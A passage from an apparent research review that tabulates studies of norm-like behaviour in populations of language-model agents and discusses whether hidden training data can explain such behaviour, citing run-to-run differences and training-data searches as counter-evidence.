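The table applies the tests to the main cases. "Probably" means that the agents could affect one another's stakes and that their behaviour suggests this mattered.

| Case | Does behaviour become more alike? | Do reactions maintain it? | Do runs settle differently? | Tests of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter game, 24 agents (Ashery and colleagues) | Yes | Probably; never tested by removing the payoffs | Yes, with strong favourites | Model changed; pre-trained version measured alone |
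| "White" or "African", 1,000 GPT-4o agents (Flint and colleagues) | Yes | Probably; never tested by removing the payoffs | No | Model and group size changed |
| Opinions, 50 agents (De Marzo and colleagues) | Yes | No evident stake | Yes, from some uneven starts | Model and prompt changed |
| Donor game (Vallinder and Hughes) | In some runs | Partly tested: less information about past gifts weakened cooperation | Yes, in five runs | Model changed |
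| Pricing programs (Calvano and colleagues) | Yes | Probably: a rival answered a forced price cut | Yes, in 1,000 runs | No human text involved |
| Asch-style questions (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | No: the peers are lines of text | Never tested in a population | Versions before and after tuning compared |
| Simulated bar (Takata and colleagues) | Yes | Never tested | No, in ten runs | Bar replaced by a library |
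| Fishing limit, original Qwen3-32B (Kumar and colleagues) | Already alike in the first month | Never tested | No, in five runs | Training text changed |
| Moltbook | Disputed | Never tested | Never tested: only one site | Only human involvement examined |
| Claude town's law on testing claims (Akkil and colleagues) | Unclear | Never tested | Figures from only one run | Never tested for this law |

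The fishing limit that looks like a norm probably began with agents separately working out the sustainable share. When one differently trained agent joined four copies of the original model, each copy caught 10 tons in the first month, before any agent had seen another's catch or discussed a limit. The copies' reactions to overfishing came later.

The largest gap is in the test of maintenance. Anagnou and Salge note that most published studies weren't designed to run it, and fixing this would often be easy. In the letter game, experimenters could establish a convention and then reward agents whether or not they match. In the donor game, they could hide all records of past gifts. The test is much harder on Moltbook, where outside researchers can't switch off votes and replies.

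### Blaming unknown training data

Whatever a population of agents does, a critic can say that some unknown passage in the training text explains it. Barrie and Törnberg call data leakage a seemingly "fundamental and intractable issue" for simulations like these unless researchers strictly control the training data. Since commercial developers rarely publish their training text, this objection seems impossible to refute.

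But unknown training text can't explain why two runs of the same model end differently, because both runs use the same weights. The same applies when GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" reverses with the network. A critic could reply that the training data included something relevant to each network, but that would concede that the network determined which response appeared.

The objection also has to make predictions, or it is only a way to avoid defeat. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a case in which it did. The paper repeated a study of whether agents' friendships follow a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, in which, for example, two friends should share their enemies. About 61% of groups of three were balanced in Heider's sense when the prompt labeled who was a friend and who was an enemy, compared with about 34% when the agents had to infer this from conversation. Hiding the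 labels also made the task harder, which could explain some of the drop. But agents who saw the labels often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is good evidence that they were drawing on text from their training.

Researchers can sometimes check the training text itself. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search of the published training data for several open models, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, found none of the questions the study used to test whether models understand false beliefs. Such a search can rule out copies of a test more easily than the general idea behind it, which may appear in thousands of stories.

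The objection is strongest where every run of a model ends the same way, as in the simulated bar experiment. Training on the same human text could produce that result, but so could the payoffs or the layout of the grid. Researchers can vary the payoffs and the layout, but to test the effect of the text they need a model whose training they control. OpenAI controls GPT-4o's training, so outside researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an open model, which may behave differently.
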